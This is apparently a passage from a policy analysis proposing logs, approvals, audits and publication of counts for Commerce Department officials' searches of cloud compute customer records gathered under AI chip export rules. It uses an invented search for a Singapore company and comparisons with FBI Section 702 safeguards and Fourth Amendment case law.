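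General federal rules fill part of the gap. Since 2021 the White House budget office has required agencies to keep security logs for their computer systems, generally for 30 months. The Bureau's systems therefore probably record who signed in and when. These logs are designed for tracing hackers, so they may not show an auditor why someone ran a search.

Researchers have mostly asked what providers should do. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make compute providers identify their largest customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. In 2024 Heim and other colleagues described four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. They also argued that a provider can estimate the type and amount of a customer's computing without reading its code or data, which would limit what an official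 could learn from the records. But neither proposal's main recommendations include a log of officials' searches.

### What commenters asked for in 2024

Civil-liberties groups and cloud companies mostly wanted the government to collect less. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) objected most to the section on large AI training runs. That section would require providers to report information about foreign customers who might be training certain models, including their names, payment details and network addresses.

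The Stored Communications Act (1986) generally bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving the government such records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. CDT argued that the reports would force providers to break this law, and that network addresses might require a court order. The Department relied on a general law about economic emergencies, which CDT argued could not override such a specific statute. Salgado and Litt (2024) made a similar argument in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. Litt had been the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Salgado had worked on computer crime at the Justice Department and later handled government demands at Google.

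This looks like a strong objection to the 2024 proposal, but the Act may be little help against the export rule of January 2026, because it lets a provider share customer records, apart from the content of messages and files, with private parties. The Act therefore probably allows a data center to give its customer list to a chip seller, and the seller to attach the list to a license application, even though the list then reaches the government without a subpoena.

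Other commenters worried about what would happen to the records. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*, large stores of customer data would attract government orders and hackers. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Microsoft asked the Department to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements." CDT wanted providers to destroy copies of Americans' passports promptly after checking them, and to keep less information on foreigners for less time.

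CDT did not ask the Department to log officials' searches, which is understandable because a group trying to stop the government from receiving records has little reason to propose rules for searching them. But the government has since begun to receive customer lists through chip licenses, so it should not wait for the cloud proposal to address how officials search these records.

### The Larkfield search from log to publication

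In the invented log entry, an analyst at the Bureau of Industry and Security searches chip license files for Larkfield Trading, a Singapore company that may have a Chinese owner. The table compares the existing checks on FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data with checks the Commerce Department could use.

| Step | FBI search | Larkfield search |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | FBI search system | The Bureau's database, if the Bureau adds the necessary fields |
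| Approval | FBI lawyer | The analyst's supervisor or the Bureau's lawyers |
| Routine audit | National Security Division (NSD) | No dedicated body |
| Investigation | Justice Department inspector general | Commerce Department inspector general |
| Yearly court review | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | None |
| Oversight board | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | None, unless the search concerns terrorism |
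| Published count | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | None; the Bureau could add one to its annual report |

The supervisor who approves the search at 09:52 should check that the shipping agent's tip is on file and that it names Larkfield. The supervisor may also want the case solved, so the Bureau's lawyers would be safer approvers for sensitive searches. They work for the Commerce Department's general counsel, which makes them somewhat independent of the analyst's managers.

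At 10:14 the analyst finds Larkfield in three applications, opens two and saves one data center's customer list. If the list names 60 other companies, saving it is more intrusive than the search, because the supervisor approved a search for one company and the analyst now has a file naming 61. An auditor should ask why the analyst did not copy only the line about Larkfield.

The Commerce Department has no equivalent of NSD to ask that question. Its privacy office could take on the work, but the main law such offices apply is the Privacy Act, which protects individuals, not companies. A small audit unit under the general counsel might be a better choice, with a legal duty to report violations to the inspector general and Congress. NSD's audits are useful largely because it has a duty to report to a court.

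The audit unit would need logs from several offices. The State, Defense and Energy Departments help review export licenses, and their staff may have copies of the same lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that a separate office within it, for communications technology, was responsible for the cloud proposal. If each office kept its own log, an auditor who read only one would miss searches in the others.

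The inspector general can investigate the Larkfield search and subpoena documents from companies, but no law requires a regular review like the one Congress ordered for the FBI. Congressional committees can also request license files. The main gap is review by judges, because the export control statute exempts the Bureau from the law normally used to challenge agency decisions in court. Larkfield would therefore have trouble suing even if it learned of the search. A judge might examine the search if prosecutors later charged the company.

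The Bureau could publish the number of searches, the number that named no customer, and the number that auditors found improper, all without naming anyone. The statute's secrecy rules for license applications are not a good reason to withhold totals like these.

### Company secrets and foreign customers

Many of the FBI's extra safeguards protect people such as politicians and journalists. For compute customer records, the obvious risk is commercial. A competitor who learned that an AI start-up's rented chips had risen from 1,000 to 5,000 in a month could guess that it had begun training a large model. The names of the start-up's owners could reveal an investor it has not announced.

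Companies take this risk seriously. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, data centers and web hosts, told the Department that ownership information is often "highly commercially sensitive and valuable." Its members rarely ask for it. Resellers also guard their customer lists from the cloud companies that supply them, because those companies could use the lists to sell to the customers directly.

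Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose, without authorization, trade secrets they learn at work. The penalty is up to a year in prison and loss of the job. But the crime is disclosure, and an official who reads a start-up's file and takes a job with its rival the next year may never hand over a document. The query log could then be the only evidence that the official read the file.

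An auditor could compare the log with the financial disclosure forms that many federal employees file. If an analyst owns shares in a cloud company and repeatedly searches for its competitors' customers, someone should ask why. The Bureau could also require a lawyer's approval for searches about AI developers and news organizations, much as the FBI requires senior approval for searches about politicians.

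Existing protections are harder to apply to foreign customers. The Privacy Act requires agencies to record many disclosures outside the agency, but only when the records are about citizens or permanent residents. The FBI's approval rules apply to U.S. person queries, so they would not cover queries about Larkfield, a Singapore company. The Department of Commerce's cloud proposal uses a third definition, which counts anyone located in the United States as a U.S. person. A Singaporean engineer on a temporary visa in Texas would therefore be a U.S. person under the proposal but not under surveillance law.

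The simplest solution is to require a logged reason and approval for searching any customer's records, whatever the customer's nationality, as one FBI field office already does for all its Section 702 searches.

An analyst who searches for Larkfield doesn't yet know who owns it, and the same search may expose dozens of innocent companies. The tip could also be false, perhaps because the shipping agent works for a rival. A written reason lets an auditor notice if the same source keeps accusing its competitors. Some members of Congress might still object that the extra paperwork protects a Chinese military supplier, and foreigners abroad generally have no Fourth Amendment rights.

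CDT and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition both warned that intrusive rules could send foreign customers to non-US providers. This is plausible for rules about identity documents. The risk of losing customers is a weaker argument for the safeguards discussed here, because nobody has shown that customers choose a provider based on how officials log their searches.

### Pattern searches and the number of searches

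Officials looking for hidden Chinese customers will often have no name to search for. Suppose a database holds 2,000 customers, of which 20 are secretly Chinese-owned. An analyst searches for heavy users who pay in cryptocurrency and connect through several countries. The search finds 18 of the 20, but it also matches 99 of the other 1,980 customers, or 5 percent. Only 18 of the 117 results, about 15 percent, are companies the analyst wanted.

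That may still be a good search, because checking 117 companies is much easier than checking 2,000. But it exposes 99 companies that have done nothing wrong.

The Bureau could split such a search into two stages. At first the analyst would see only the number of matches and could narrow the conditions. The analyst would then need approval to see names, and the approver would consider both the search's purpose and how many innocent companies it would probably reveal. If fewer than, say, five customers matched, the software should treat the request as a search for named customers, since the conditions might describe one particular company.

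Auditors may be able to check every search, at least initially. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 100 more license applications a year from its January rule. Suppose its staff ran 3,000 customer searches a year for all purposes, a third of the number of U.S. person queries that the FBI's small audit unit checked in the year after RISAA. Auditors would have about 58 searches to review each week. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, about half of one person's working time. A full review is also more likely than a sample to catch rare abuse.

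Automatic searches could quickly become too numerous for auditors to review individually. Comparing 2,000 customers with a list of banned companies every night would produce 730,000 checks a year. Auditors could instead review the matching rule whenever someone changes it, and check each file that a person opens because of a match.

### Protecting the log itself

The Larkfield log entry is more sensitive than most of the customer records it describes. It shows that the Bureau suspects Larkfield and that a shipping agent provided the tip. It also names the laboratory that the Bureau suspects of owning the company. Someone who stole the entry could warn Larkfield and might identify the agent.

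Spies have sought information related to government surveillance before. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that the Chinese hackers who broke into Google a few years earlier had gained access to a database with information about court-ordered surveillance. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China had broken into phone companies' networks and copied some information that was subject to law-enforcement requests.

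These cases are a reason to protect the log, but they also complicate leaving queries with providers. A provider's log gives auditors an independent record, but it puts a list of suspects on the provider's computers, possibly in another country. For export cases, the provider's copy could contain only the time, an order number and the encrypted search terms, with the inspector general holding the key.

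The Bureau could also store the stated reason for a search separately from the rest of its log. An auditor checking for missing approvals doesn't need to know who the shipping agent is. Only an auditor judging whether the facts justified the search would need to open the reason. The system should record each time someone opens it, because an insider could browse the log to find out whom the Bureau suspects. Few people would need access, so these records would be quick to check.

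Deleting the log early would reduce what hackers could steal, but it would also destroy evidence. Germany's one-year limit on keeping logs of phone look-ups is too short, because many of the abuses at other agencies took years to come out. Keeping the log for five years would match how long exporters must keep their own records.

### Delay, cost and secrecy

Most searches would probably support ordinary license reviews, for which a 1995 executive order generally allows up to 90 days, so there should usually be time to get a search approved. A shipment of chips can leave port in an hour, but customs officers can detain a suspicious one while the Bureau investigates.

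Some cases will still be urgent, for example if a banned company has begun a training run on rented chips at night. RISAA's emergency exception would not cover such a case because it requires a threat of death or serious injury. The Bureau would need its own exception that lets an analyst write down the reason, search immediately and have a lawyer review the search the next day. Having an approver on call at night and on weekends would reduce the need for this exception. It should not cover pattern searches, because a single one could expose hundreds of companies' records before anyone reviewed the search.

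Industry's cost estimates mostly cover collecting the records. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited a presidential advisory committee's finding that customer-identification rules are costly and do little to reduce abuse at scale. The Department estimated that each customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that banks spend $500 to $4,500 per check. That figure comes from a company that sells software for such checks, however, and a bank's review of a corporate client is probably more thorough. One coalition member estimated that a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program.

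Logging officials' searches would cost providers much less, because the government would do most of the work. If approving each of 3,000 searches took five minutes, approvals would add 250 hours a year to the 1,000 hours of auditing. The software would probably cost more than the staff, especially if the Bureau had to add it to an old system, as the FBI's experience suggests. Including the log when the Bureau first builds a customer database would be cheaper.

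Officials may also argue that they alone can judge which searches must stay secret. A federal appeals court rejected a similar claim in 2025, according to *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order*, a summary on a website for federal public defenders. The trial court had let investigators decide for themselves which of their subpoenas to X to hide from its users, but the appeals court held that a court must decide.

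That ruling does not cover searches of the government's own databases, but Congress could apply the same principle to delayed notice. A judge rather than the Bureau would then decide whether to extend the delay in notifying Larkfield of the search, for instance to protect the shipping agent. Once notified, Larkfield could correct a false accusation, though it might already have lost a shipment of chips because of it.

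### Whether business records deserve less protection

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not object when investigators got his checks and deposit slips from the bank. A cloud customer's name and card number seem similar to those bank records, so on this view officials should be free to search them.

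The Court limited the doctrine in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant. The Court held that they generally needed one for a week or more of such records, because the records gave a detailed picture of his life and his phone created them automatically. It left ordinary business records under the older rule.

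Compute customer records fall on both sides of this line. A billing address resembles Miller's deposit slips. The log of network addresses that the Department of Commerce proposed is closer to Carpenter's location records, because it could show years of a solo developer's workdays, trips and nights at home. But in 2018 and 2019 two federal appeals courts allowed police to get network addresses without a warrant. The log would also reveal little about any one employee of a company whose 300 employees share one connection. Larkfield would have an even weaker claim to protection because it is a foreign company.

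The law is still disputed. The Stored Communications Act lets investigators get many customer records without showing probable cause. In *Impractical and Unconstitutional*, McCutcheon (2024) attacks the Act in light of Carpenter. McCutcheon is an assistant attorney general in Texas but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

The constitutional dispute matters less for query logs, though, because the third-party doctrine concerns when the government needs a warrant, and logging a reason is much less demanding than getting a warrant. Congress can also protect records that the Constitution does not. Two years after Miller, it passed a law giving bank customers notice of many government requests and a chance to object. That law covers only individuals and small partnerships, so most corporate cloud customers would need a new law.

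Providers also have rights. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand. The Court based its decision on the hotel owners' rights rather than the guests' privacy, holding that owners must have a chance to get a neutral review before being punished for refusing. A cloud operator could make a similar argument against a demand for its customer list, but once it has handed the list over, it has no comparable chance to object to each later search.
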